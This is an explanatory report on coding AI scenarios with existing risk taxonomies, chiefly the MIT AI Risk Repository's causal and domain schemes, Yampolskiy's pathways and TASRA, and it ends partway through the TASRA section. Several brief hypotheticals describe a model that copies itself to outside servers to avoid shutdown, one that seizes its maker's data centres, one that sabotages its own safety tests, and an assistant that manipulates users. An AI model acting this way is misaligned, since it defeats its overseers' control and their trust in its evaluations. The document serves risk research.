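# Using existing taxonomies of AI risk to code AI scenarios and find gaps

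## What turns a risk taxonomy into a coding scheme

An AI risk taxonomy is a published set of categories for sorting the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause, such as discrimination, cyberattacks or a loss of human control over AI systems. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 74 documents that classify AI risks, all but five of them from after 2020. Academics, forecasters and policy institutes have also written AI scenarios, which are accounts of how the technology might develop and where that might lead. Because the subjects overlap, a researcher can try using a taxonomy to code the scenarios, which means assigning each one to categories according to set rules, and then look for categories, or combinations of categories, that contain no scenarios. Few people designed their taxonomies for coding, however, and categories that work well for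 a list of hazards can fail when applied to a story.

### Risk entries, scenarios and whole futures

The first step in coding is choosing what to code. The smallest unit is the risk entry, one harm or hazard listed in a document with no surrounding story. An invented but typical entry would be "AI tools could help criminals write malware." The reader doesn't learn when this happens, what follows, or whether anyone stops the criminals.

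A scenario is a described course of events from a starting situation to an outcome. In an invented example, most European banks hand their fraud checks to a single AI system in 2029, a gang learns to fool it, card payments stop for nine days, and governments nationalize the payment networks. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) adopts the definition by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who called a scenario a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causal processes and decision points. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a description of a situation that might come about and that a reader can trace back to the present. Under both definitions, a scenario describes what happens and how it comes about, whereas a risk entry usually describes only what happens.

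A whole future is everything a scenario includes about technology, institutions, benefits, harms and outcome. Suppose the bank story runs to ten pages. Before the fraud, the system had made small loans much cheaper. Afterwards, an international inspectorate licenses systems of its kind, and hospitals use a descendant of it to find tumours early. By 2040, most people in the story are better off than their parents were. A coder who records only "financial crime" captures the harm but leaves out the cheaper loans, the licensing, the medical use and the improvement in most people's lives.

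A list of risks, however long, does not make a set of futures, because risks can occur together while whole futures are alternatives. Malware, job losses and polluted news can all arrive in the same decade, but at most one future comes true. Lists also leave out the connections between risks. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their database does not capture the likelihood or severity of risks, or the interactions between them. In the bank story, the interaction between a technical weakness and a political response is most of the plot.

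The word "risk" narrows the view further. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a founding paper of quantitative risk analysis, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) imagine an heir who will receive either one million dollars or two. The heir is uncertain, but nobody would call the situation risky, because risk requires damage as well as uncertainty. They define risk as a set of triplets (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. They generate the scenarios by asking "What can happen?", which they immediately narrow to what can go wrong. This restriction is sensible for someone assessing a reactor, but it means that someone mapping futures has, before reading any scenarios, excluded every course of events that goes well. Taxonomies of benefits could fill part of this gap, but there seem to be fewer of them, and *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*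 (2026) notes that the positive impacts of AI still lack a comprehensive taxonomy.

### Variables, values, cells and gaps

A coding scheme is a taxonomy plus rules that let a reader assign each text a value on each variable. A variable is a dimension on which scenarios differ, such as speed, and its values are the options on that dimension, such as "fast" and "slow". A cell is a combination of one value from each variable. A residual code is a value, such as "Other", for anything that fits no named category.

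An old case from the oil industry shows how these parts work together. Scenario planners use the word "driver" for a variable whose values distinguish one future from another. Abdelwahed and colleagues give a simplified version of an exercise that planners at Shell ran in 1972, the year before the oil embargo. Its two drivers are whether the cartel of oil producers stays united and whether the Middle East stays at peace. Each driver has two values, which makes four cells, and the simplified exercise has a narrative for two of them.

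| | Region at war | Region at peace |
|---|---|---|
| Cartel united | Embargo and shortage | No narrative |
| Cartel divided | No narrative | Continued growth |

Neither empty cell has a narrative. A united cartel in a peaceful region was roughly the projection of the time, in which present trends continue undisturbed, so planners already had it in mind. War with a divided cartel is the stranger case, and whether anyone should have written it up is a matter of judgement. An empty cell is therefore not necessarily a gap, which is a possible and relevant kind of future that no scenario in the collection describes. The table shows which cells are empty, but someone still has to argue that one of them is possible and matters. Even when a cell is full, its scenarios may not cover every future that belongs there, because many different courses of events can lead to the same combination of values.

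### What coding is for

People code scenarios partly because authors use different vocabularies. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the disagreement about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive to forecasters meaning different things by it. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Two scenarios that both feature "human-level AI" may therefore describe quite different machines. Terms for harms vary in meaning too. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking sensitive training data or to citizens' freedom from government surveillance. Scenario writing itself has no settled name, and Barnett and colleagues warn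 that researchers who know only speculative design, for example, may miss what scenario planners have done. A coder can compare such texts by ignoring the labels and recording what the machines in each story can do, or exactly what happens to whom.

The other purpose is to see what is missing. Collections of scenarios are usually small and rarely balanced. A planning workshop typically produces three to five narratives, according to Abdelwahed and colleagues, so some futures never get explored. Larger official sets can lean heavily toward one type of threat, and counting scenarios on that single variable is enough to show it. Of the 15 National Planning Scenarios that the US government once used to prepare for emergencies, 12 concerned terrorism. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that this skewed the list of capabilities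 that officials derived from the scenarios.

Authors occasionally point out a gap in their own scenarios. Sarma and colleagues list the conditions that could bring a long stagnation in AI, including a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit and a public backlash. They say such a future would substantially change the strategic landscape, but decline to develop it in detail. Most scenario collections include no such statement, so readers have to find the gaps by coding the scenarios.

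### Five tests for a candidate scheme

Information systems researchers have studied at length what makes a classification sound. In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) examined 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and could not identify the method behind 30 of them. They define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics, such that every object has exactly one characteristic on each dimension. In a coding scheme, a dimension is a variable and a characteristic is one of its values. Researchers still use the procedure built on this definition, but *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) found that they apply it without much consistency or transparency. A taxonomy that cites the method may therefore not meet the definition, so it is worth checking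 directly.

Five tests matter for coding scenarios. Coverage and exclusivity come from the definition, while fit, independence and information must be added because the scheme is applied to stories.

Whether a taxonomy fits depends on the unit being coded. Nickerson and colleagues had to define the unit even for phone software, where they count a service that both provides information about music and sells music files as two applications. The same problem arises with a variable that records whether a harm occurs before or after an AI system's release. In one story, engineers lose control of a model during training, and years later its released successor shuts down a power grid, so the story has no single timing. The coder can handle this by setting a rule, such as coding the harm that leads most directly to the outcome, and applying it to every text. This is better than splitting the story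 into two risk entries, which would turn the scenario back into a list.

A variable has coverage when every case fits one of its values. A variable for takeoff, the stage at which AI capability pulls away from the human level, might have the values "fast" and "slow". Neither value fits a scenario in which progress stops in 2031 and takeoff never happens.

The usual remedy is a residual code, for which Kaplan and Garrick give the classic argument. Critics of a US study of reactor accidents had objected that the list of possible scenarios is infinite while any analysis is finite, and said they feared accidents nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category for every scenario not otherwise on the list. This makes the list logically complete, and analysts can then debate the probability of that category. A residual code is less useful for coding published stories. "Other"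 gives the stagnation story a place, but it may also hold a story in which capability rises and then collapses. These stories have little in common, so the variable needs another value if many texts receive the residual code.

A scheme fails on exclusivity when one case gets two values of the same variable. If "cause" can be "human misuse" or "AI malfunction", both values apply to a story in which thieves steal a model that then deceives them and spreads on its own. Many published taxonomies have this problem because, as Slattery and colleagues observe, they tend to sacrifice exclusivity for coverage. Double coding is often the right choice for an index or a search tool, but in a search for gaps it lets one story occupy several cells, which can make a thinly covered part of the map look full. Splitting the variable into "misuse: yes or no" and "malfunction: yes or no" is cleaner, though it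 makes the scheme longer.

Variables are independent when a scenario's value on one leaves its value on another open. Adding a third variable to the oil example, "embargo in force: yes or no", would break this rule. In the model that Abdelwahed and colleagues build, an embargo requires a united cartel, so the cell "embargo, cartel divided" must stay empty, and a careless reader would report it as an unexplored future. Nickerson and colleagues set a weaker requirement, that no dimension duplicate another. "Embargo" and "united cartel" meet it, because a united cartel may also choose to keep selling. Independence depends on which combinations of values are possible, even if some never appear in the collection. If every fast-takeoff story in the collection ends with a single AI system in power, that may only show that authors have copied one another, and the missing combination deserves a closer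 look.

Finally, the text must usually contain enough information for the coder to assign a value. If a story's only line relevant to intent is "By 2035 the machines ran the economy and nobody could switch them off," the coder can only guess whether the outcome was intended. Short entries are especially prone to this problem. Of the 1,725 risks that Slattery and colleagues extracted, 136 gave too little information to judge who or what caused the harm, whether it was on purpose, or when it happened. Coders can mark such cases "Not stated", but they should keep that value separate from "Other", which is for information that the text gives but the scheme does not cover. Two coders working separately should also reach the same values. Barnett and colleagues, for example, screened abstracts of computing papers in repeated rounds until their agreement on which to include reached a Cohen's kappa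 of 0.94 (the measure corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1).

### Why a sound scheme can still miss the gaps

A scheme that passes all five tests is sound, but it may still not be useful for finding gaps, because it can only show gaps along the variables it records. Suppose forty stories of AI catastrophe are coded for speed and for whether one AI system or many hold power. The values cover every story without overlapping, the variables vary freely, the texts are clear, and all four cells contain stories. A reader who looked only at the grid would conclude that the collection was complete, although it contains no future in which AI raises living standards and governments keep control of AI. The grid cannot show this gap because it has no cell for that future.

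The scenario library of Mengesha and colleagues is more careful but has the same property. They chose four classes of AI crisis and three two-valued variables for each class, then set out to collect a scenario for every combination. For the class "loss of control", the variables are how concentrated access to the technology is, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves recursively. Whether anyone intends the outcome is a variable for the other three classes but not for this one. All eight loss-of-control cells could therefore be filled with accidents, without any scenario in which a person sets an AI system loose on purpose. The library is also designed to contain only crises, so it leaves out futures without one. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of classes and variables limits what anyone can find, and that a different team would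 define a different set of possible scenarios.

Nickerson and colleagues make a related point about a taxonomy's purpose. Someone who wants to compare computers by processing power will record processor speed and memory, while someone interested in how people use them will record the user interface. Both classifications can be sound, but neither can replace the other. Nickerson and colleagues consider it necessary, but not sufficient, for a taxonomy to be concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. They suspect that the sufficient conditions depend on what the taxonomy is for.

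Part of their procedure works against a search for gaps. If no object has some characteristic, they tell the researcher to find one that does or delete the characteristic. They also regard a characteristic that all or nearly all objects share as useless, because it doesn't distinguish between them. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), which classifies the ways AI agents exchange messages, still uses the rule about empty characteristics and gives as an example of a stopping condition that every characteristic has an instance. These rules work well for describing what exists. But if they were applied to forty scenarios that all end in catastrophe, the scheme would lose the variable "outcome", and with it the most important fact about the collection.

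A taxonomy stripped of unused values can still show unused combinations of values. When Nickerson and colleagues classified 15 mobile applications on seven dimensions, they noticed that none was a private group application in which users only report information and no money changes hands. They suggested one, a service through which older adults could tell a circle of friends how they are. They could see this gap only because each of its characteristics already occurred in some other application. If the characteristics of a possible future occur nowhere in the collection, a taxonomy without unused values can't show that it is missing. A coder looking for gaps should therefore keep any value that could apply to a possible future, even if no text has received it yet.

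A coding scheme may still lack variables that nobody thought to include. No procedure can list them all, but borrowing from schemes built for different purposes is an easy way to find some. Causal schemes sort risks by what brings them about, while others sort them by who is responsible for society-wide harm. Takeover schemes distinguish the ways AI systems might come to make the most consequential decisions. Technical schemes trace the fault to how developers train or specify a system. Others separate sudden catastrophes from those that accumulate, and a few include futures that may not end in catastrophe.

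## Coding causes with the MIT AI Risk Repository

Scenario coders who want to classify causes can start from the AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues maintain at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. The version published in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026 sorts 1,725 risk entries using two taxonomies. The Causal Taxonomy records who or what causes a risk, whether the outcome was expected, and when in the life of an AI system it occurs, while the Domain Taxonomy records the kind of harm. Slattery and colleagues wrote definitions and rules for both taxonomies and applied them to the whole collection, so coders can consult worked examples as well as definitions.

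### From eight pathways to three variables

The team built the Causal Taxonomy using best-fit framework synthesis, a method that Carroll, Booth and Cooper demonstrated in 2011 with a review of people's views on preventive drugs. Researchers choose the published framework that best suits their purpose and code their material with it. They then look for common themes in whatever does not fit, revise the framework to include them, and code again until the framework covers everything relevant. This is faster than building categories from nothing, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the first framework shapes how researchers interpret the documents and may not match the views expressed in them.

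Their first framework was Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which they chose because it was simple, comprehensive, well defined and often cited. Yampolskiy classifies the ways an AI system can become dangerous by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause. The four causes are people acting on purpose, people making mistakes, the system's environment, and the system itself, for instance when it repeatedly improves itself. This gives eight pathways, labelled A to H. For example, a person who uses a language model to generate fake news for political gain is on path B (on purpose, after deployment).

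"Cause" covered both whether the danger came from inside or outside the system and whether anyone intended it, so the team had to separate these two questions before coding. Including values for "both" and "unclear", their first version had four values for cause, five for intent and four for timing, which made 80 combinations. Three coders tried it on a sample of entries and found "cause" too broad, since intent and timing seemed to be parts of it. In practice they had been recording the main actor, so the team renamed the variable "Actor". They also moved "environmental" from intent to actor, because they had used it only when there was no actor. After a second trial, two coders concluded that two main values and an "Other" were enough for each variable. Four experts and prospective users then reviewed the result. One objected that "actor" blurs the difference between agents and tools (people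 kill with guns, but guns are not actors), and the team renamed the variable "Entity".

| Yampolskiy's cause | The team's first reading | Closest final values |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | External, intentional | Human, Intentional |
| By mistake | External, unintentional | Human, Unintentional |
| Environment | External, environmental | Other, Unintentional |
| Independently | Internal, unintentional | AI, Unintentional |

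The final scheme also allows the combination "AI, Intentional", which matches none of the eight pathways as the team first interpreted them. The coders assigned this combination to about half of the entries on AI systems pursuing their own goals.

### Definitions and rules

The three variables have three values each, which makes 27 possible combinations. The definitions below paraphrase those of Slattery and colleagues, and the examples come from their supplement.

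| Variable | Value | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk | Choosing poor training data |
| Entity | AI | A decision or action of an AI system causes the risk | Generating harmful content |
| Entity | Other | The risk arises from human–AI interaction, or the cause is ambiguous or unstated | Threats from the software tools used to build a model |
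| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | Programming a system to deceive |
| Intent | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | Bias from incomplete training data |
| Intent | Other | The intent is unclear, or could be either | A system that infringes privacy through the data it collects |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment | Coding errors that leave a model vulnerable |
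| Timing | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment | Malicious use |
| Timing | Other | The risk spans both phases, or the time is unstated | The electricity and water that models consume |

The team defines "deployment" as use by end users rather than only by developers, a definition they had to supply because Yampolskiy gave none. This affects how some scenarios are coded. Suppose a company uses a powerful model in-house for two years to design its successors, and the model then takes control of the company's data centres. Despite the two years of in-house use, the takeover counts as pre-deployment because no customer has used the model.

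The meaning of timing also changed between Yampolskiy's work and the repository. Yampolskiy was concerned with when a system becomes dangerous, while the repository records when the risk occurs. If a model acquires a bad goal in training and acts on it after release, the timing is pre-deployment for Yampolskiy but could be any of the three values in the repository. The difficulty shows in the coding of AI systems pursuing their own goals, where 18% of entries are coded as before deployment, 33% as after and 48% as Other. For scenarios, it would be clearer to use two variables, one for when the fault arises and one for when the harm occurs.

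The main coding rule is to record what the document presents, regardless of what the coder believes. If an entry read "AI will put millions out of work", the coder would record AI as the entity, even if they thought employers make that decision. The rule is sensible for published scenarios too, because it keeps the coder's views about AI out of the data, but it makes the code depend on the author's phrasing. Of the entries on inequality and declining job quality, 46% have a human cause, 33% an AI cause and 20% neither, and some of that variation probably comes from how the entries are worded.

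One person coded each entry. Three team members divided the work and discussed entries where necessary. Each entry gets exactly one value on each variable, and the coder chooses Other if more than one applies.

This last rule works better for a one-line entry than for a scenario. In a story of any length, people and AI systems both make decisions, some events are expected and others aren't, and things happen both before and after release. Coders who apply the rule strictly would code such a story as Other on all three variables, the same as a text that gives no cause. Using separate yes-or-no variables for human and AI decisions avoids this. Coding only the final harm would too, but it would discard the earlier part of the story.

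### What the 27 cells contain

Slattery and colleagues coded 1,480 entries (86%) with the Causal Taxonomy. They discarded entries with too little information and another 87 that did not fit their definition of a risk, such as one that read "Governance - Regulation" without describing how regulation would be a risk. AI systems are the cause in 42% of the coded entries and humans in 38%. Intentional and unintentional risks account for 35% each. 62% of the risks occur after deployment and 13% before. The remaining entries are coded as Other, which makes up 20% for entity, 30% for intent and 25% for timing.

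| Timing | Entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Other intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | Human | 2% | 3% | <2% |
| Pre-deployment | AI | <2% | 2% | <2% |
| Pre-deployment | Other | <2% | <2% | <2% |
| Post-deployment | Human | 18% | 4% | 3% |
| Post-deployment | AI | 5% | 14% | 9% |
| Post-deployment | Other | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Other timing | Human | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Other timing | AI | 3% | 4% | 3% |
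| Other timing | Other | <2% | 2% | 8% |

Two cells hold 32% of the entries, with 18% for humans who intentionally cause harm with a deployed system and 14% for deployed systems that cause harm unintentionally. If the three variables were statistically independent, their totals would predict only about 8% and 9%. Deployed systems that cause harm intentionally account for 5% of the entries and humans who cause it unintentionally for 4%, roughly half of what independence would predict. Risk lists evidently cover mostly bad people and faulty machines. They give less space to well-meaning people who make a terrible mistake, or capable machines that do harm on purpose, though many scenarios involve one or the other.

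Eight of the 27 cells don't use the code Other for any variable, and they contain only about half of the entries. The rest are coded Other on at least one of the three variables. This makes the scheme weak for finding gaps, because those entries may belong in cells that appear to have few entries.

The published table also makes it hard to tell which cells are empty. Slattery and colleagues give no figure for a cell with less than 2% of the 1,480 entries, so it could contain anywhere from 0 to 29. One of these cells is "AI, Intentional, Pre-deployment", where a story about a model that sabotages its own safety tests would belong. A coder who needs the exact number can download the database for free and count the entries.

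The percentages are shares of coded entries, so the 18% for intentional human misuse doesn't measure how likely such misuse is or how much damage it will do. The team counted categories and subcategories in other people's lists, so an author who divides fraud into ten kinds contributes ten entries. The shares also change as the repository grows. The first version, from August 2024, drew on 43 documents, and ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* gave its shares as 51% for AI and 34% for humans, with 10% before deployment and 65% after. The most likely reason for the change is the 31 documents that the team has added since, which vary greatly in how finely they divide risks. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), nine documents added in April 2025 contributed about 600 entries, while nine added that December contributed about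 200.

### Whose intent?

Intent is easy to code when a fraudster uses a chatbot, but it is ambiguous when the AI system is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those of its makers. Suppose engineers train a model to maximise a data centre's output, and the model copies itself to outside servers so that nobody can switch it off. This outcome is intentional from the model's side, because the model expected it and worked towards it, but unintentional from the engineers' side, because they did not expect it.

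Slattery and colleagues describe Intent as the expected or unexpected outcome of "an entity pursuing a goal", which suggests that it depends on what the entity that caused the risk expected. On that reading, the escaped model is "AI, Intentional". Other parts of their work suggest otherwise. They first read Yampolskiy's independent pathways as unintentional, and their example of an intentional risk is a system that somebody programs to deceive, where the intent is the programmer's. In the subdomain for AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones, the coders marked 52% of entries Intentional, 14% Unintentional and 34% Other. Some of this variation reflects real differences between the documents, but it would still be a nuisance in a collection of scenarios, because two stories with the same plot could land in different cells if one author wrote "the system decided" and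 the other "the system malfunctioned".

The word "expected" is also a problem, because an outcome can be expected without being wanted. Companies that build data centres know that the electricity they use will produce carbon emissions. Read literally, the definition makes those emissions intentional, because they are an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Yet the coders marked 67% of the entries on environmental harm Unintentional and only 10% Intentional, presumably because most authors present the damage as a side effect.

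A scenario coder can deal with the first problem by replacing Intent with two variables: whether the people in charge of the system expected the outcome, and whether the system pursued it. The escaped model is then "no" on the first and "yes" on the second. An autonomous weapon that destroys its assigned target is "yes" on both, and a hiring tool that unexpectedly rejects qualified women is "no" on both. A gang's use of a model to write scam emails is "yes" on the first and "no" on the second if the model treats the emails as ordinary letters. For foreseen side effects, the variable about people needs a third value, "expected but not wanted". Scenarios often contain enough information to code both variables, because their authors tend to explain what the AI system is trying to achieve.

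### The companion taxonomy of harms

We can't tell much about how a risk affects people from its cause alone. The code "Human, Intentional, Post-deployment" covers both a student who hands in an essay written by AI and a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. The Domain Taxonomy separates such cases by the kind of harm or hazard, using seven domains and 24 subdomains. The percentages below are shares of the entries and of the documents.

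| Domain | Subdomains | Entries | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 14% | 70% |
| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; vulnerabilities of AI systems and attacks on them | 13% | 67% |
| 3. Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality | 5% | 47% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation | 16% | 73% |
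| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency | 7% | 52% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% | 77% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 26% | 78% |

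Slattery and colleagues built this taxonomy by the same method and coded 1,506 entries with it. They started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* by Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), which sorts 20 risks into six areas that correspond roughly to the first six domains. Weidinger and colleagues marked half of the 20 risks as already observed and half as anticipated, but the repository does not keep this distinction. One coder tried the 2022 categories on 100 entries. The most common entries that did not fit were about failures of AI systems, attacks on them, and competition between developers or weak governance, so the team added a seventh domain and several subdomains. They added AI welfare after another 100 entries. After the remaining 577 entries of the first version, they separated AI systems' dangerous capabilities from their pursuit of their own goals.

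The domains overlap. For example, AI-generated disinformation could go under either Misinformation or Malicious actors. When an entry fit several subdomains, the team chose the most relevant one, whereas for causes they coded entries with several values as Other. Under the subdomain rule, a story in which disinformation leads to a power grab and then to mass unemployment would lose most of its content.

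The domains are not independent of the causes either. Domain 4 covers malicious use of AI by people, and the coders marked 89% of its entries on disinformation and surveillance as Intentional and none as Unintentional. Likewise, the definition of "false or misleading information" covers only what AI systems spread inadvertently. Crossing the 27 causal cells with the 24 subdomains gives 648 combinations, and many should be empty because of how the team defined the categories.

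The Domain Taxonomy reveals gaps in the documents' lists of risks. The typical document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, the broadest covers 20, and none covers them all. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, appear in 7% of the documents. AI welfare, the question of how to treat AI systems that might be sentient, appears in 3%, or two documents. How neglected a topic looks depends partly on whether we count entries or documents. Multi-agent risks make up 3% of the entries and competitive dynamics only 1%, but competitive dynamics appears in 21% of the documents, three times as many as multi-agent risks. A few documents evidently split multi-agent risks into many entries, so the share of documents is a better guide to which topics are neglected.

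These are thin spots rather than holes, because best-fit synthesis adds a subdomain only when existing entries call for one.

### Coding incidents and government documents

Researchers have since applied the taxonomies to other material. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms involving AI, displays codes for 988 incidents. The codes come from a tool by Simon Mylius that classifies the reports with a large language model. Mylius (2025) presented the tool as a proof of concept in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*.

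| Value | Risk entries | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 42% | 71% |
| Human | 38% | 28% |
| Other entity | 20% | 1% |
| Intentional | 35% | 42% |
| Unintentional | 35% | 57% |
| Other intent | 30% | 1% |
| Pre-deployment | 13% | 2% |
| Post-deployment | 62% | 97% |
| Other timing | 25% | 1% |

Almost no incidents are coded as Other, a striking difference from the repository. This must be partly because an incident is a particular event, with a date and often an identifiable culprit. Even so, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which reviews more than 750 incidents in the same database, concludes that uncertainty in incident reporting is unavoidable, including about cause. A classifier that leaves only one case in a hundred undecided is therefore probably assigning some causes without enough evidence. Scenarios also describe particular events, so a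 human coder can expect fewer texts that don't specify a cause than in the repository, and more that describe several.

Timing hardly distinguishes one incident from another, perhaps because the public seldom hears of problems before a product is in use. The other two variables do show change, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that the proportions of intentional and human-caused incidents have both risen every year since 2021. The Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* introduces a larger set of 1,600 incidents, again coded by a language model. To test how far such coding can replace human readers, the Initiative had two experts and eight language models classify the same ten incidents with five taxonomies, including the causal one (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). Ten incidents can cover at most ten of the 27 combinations of causal codes, so even perfect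 agreement would be weak evidence about the rarer ones.

Researchers coding government documents have used the harm categories but not the causal ones. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) piloted the approach on over 950 documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) then analysed 684 US federal documents, some enacted and some only proposed. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each document on each subdomain: 1 for no mention, 2 for a brief mention and 3 for a detailed account of measures against the risk. A document counts only if it addresses the risk itself, so a description of a regulator counts as coverage of governance failure only if it explains how the regulator might fail. Scenario coders need the same rule because many stories mention a government.

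Security vulnerabilities and attacks appear in 332 of the federal documents, multi-agent risks in nine and AI welfare in none. AI systems that pursue their own goals appear in 38, or under 6%, compared with 49% of the documents in the repository. Legislation and risk lists serve different purposes, however, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that coverage patterns reflect the priorities of this particular collection.

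A low count becomes evidence of a gap only when there is some reason to expect a higher one. Hung and colleagues found their reason in a survey of 272 experts, who rated how vulnerable 14 economic sectors are to each of the 24 kinds of risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. For risk *i* and sector *j*, they calculate

difference = (*v*ᵢⱼ − 1)/4 − *n*ᵢⱼ/*n*ᵢ

where *v*ᵢⱼ is the vulnerability rating, *n*ᵢ is the number of documents that mention the risk, and *n*ᵢⱼ is how many of those also mention the sector. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud and manipulation. A rating of 5 becomes 1 on the new scale, and 20% of the documents on that risk mention finance, so the difference is 0.8. To get one figure per sector, Hung and colleagues square the 24 differences, average them and take the square root, which gives extra weight to large mismatches.

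Finance has the largest mismatch. When the calculation also includes how detailed the documents are, finance and health care have the largest mismatches. Hung and colleagues caution that only the ranking of sectors is informative, because few documents mention every vulnerable sector and most differences are therefore positive. The collection also excludes general financial and health regulation. No document mentions AI welfare, so it distorts the results by adding its full vulnerability score to every sector's mismatch, and they repeated the analysis without it. A scenario coder could also compare coverage with an outside standard, but would need a standard for futures, which ratings of single risks do not provide.

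Anyone who combines these datasets should also check which version of the taxonomy each one uses. The AI Incident Database still describes 23 subdomains, without multi-agent risks. In the *Patterns* paper, subdomain 4.2 covers cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 covers fraud, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* and Hung and colleagues swap the two numbers.

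### Limits for scenario coding

The scheme's main weakness for reuse is that Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders can apply it reliably. The high agreement they report between reviewers, for example on 21 of 23 records, was about which documents to include in the review, not which codes to give the risks. They say they calibrated their work extensively and kept close to each author's wording. They also accept that coding every entry twice would have reduced the risk of error, and they call for a reliability study with coders from outside the team. Until someone does one, a scenario project will have to check agreement on a sample of its own texts.

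The repository does not include the likelihood or severity of risks. The expert survey that Hung and colleagues use now partly fills this gap, because it also collected judgements of how probable and how severe each kind of risk is. The survey helps less with the repository's lack of information about how risks interact.

Slattery and colleagues also concede that dividing causes into human and AI is a simplification, because many harms involve both. They say the category Other captures such cases, but it also includes entries whose cause is ambiguous or missing, so its size does not show how many entries involve both. They make a similar concession about timing, because developers now release, monitor and retrain models in continuous cycles, and "before deployment" may describe one version of a model while millions of people are using the previous one.

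The team excluded book chapters, theses, commentaries, documents not in English, and documents that discuss the consequences of AI without specifying risks. Much scenario writing probably falls under one of these exclusions, so the categories have been tested on little of it.

The value "Human" is especially coarse for stories about whole societies. It covers a lone fraudster, a company that skips safety tests to beat a rival, and a hundred companies that each make a reasonable decision to automate and together leave most people without work. The effect is visible in the entries on competitive dynamics, where 65% have a human cause but intent is split between Intentional (40%) and Unintentional (45%). Each competitor intends to win, but perhaps none intends to produce the unsafe systems that result from the race. Coding such a story properly requires knowing how many people or organisations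 contributed to the harm and whether any of them foresaw it.

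## Coding responsibility for societal-scale risks

*TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI* (Critch and Russell, 2023) already covers both how many parties contributed to a harm and what they foresaw. It sorts harms by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a single group, and whether they acted deliberately. A societal-scale harm affects a whole society, for example through its financial system, and harm to individuals counts once it is widespread enough. Most earlier papers on such risks focused on a single misaligned AI system, but Critch and Russell also wanted to include harms that arise when many systems interact or when people misuse a system that works as designed.

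### Five questions and six types

The taxonomy is a decision tree. A coder starts with a case in which AI technology leads to societal-scale harm, then answers up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology. The first "no" ends the procedure and determines the type of risk.

| Question | Type if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility | Many firms' trading programs together crash a market |
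| 2. Do the creators expect a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected | An advice chatbot spreads to half of all people in their twenties, and many quit their jobs |
| 3. Do they expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected | An email assistant makes its users distrust one another |
| 4. Do they intend to harm anyone? | Willful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system although its staff object |
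| 5. Are they primarily state actors? | Criminal weaponization | Criminals make delivery drones carry explosives |

Five "yes" answers lead to the sixth type, state weaponization, which covers the use of AI in war or repression.

The email assistant shows how the procedure works. A company with over a billion users adds a feature that drafts replies and privately explains why each one is a good idea. The feature learns from whether users send its drafts, and users send more drafts when the explanations make them nervous about giving offence. Over several years, much of the population becomes anxious and easily offended. One company built the feature, so the answer to the first question is yes. The company presumably expected a major impact, given how many users it has, but it did not expect to endanger society, so the coder stops at the third question and codes the scenario as "worse than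 expected".

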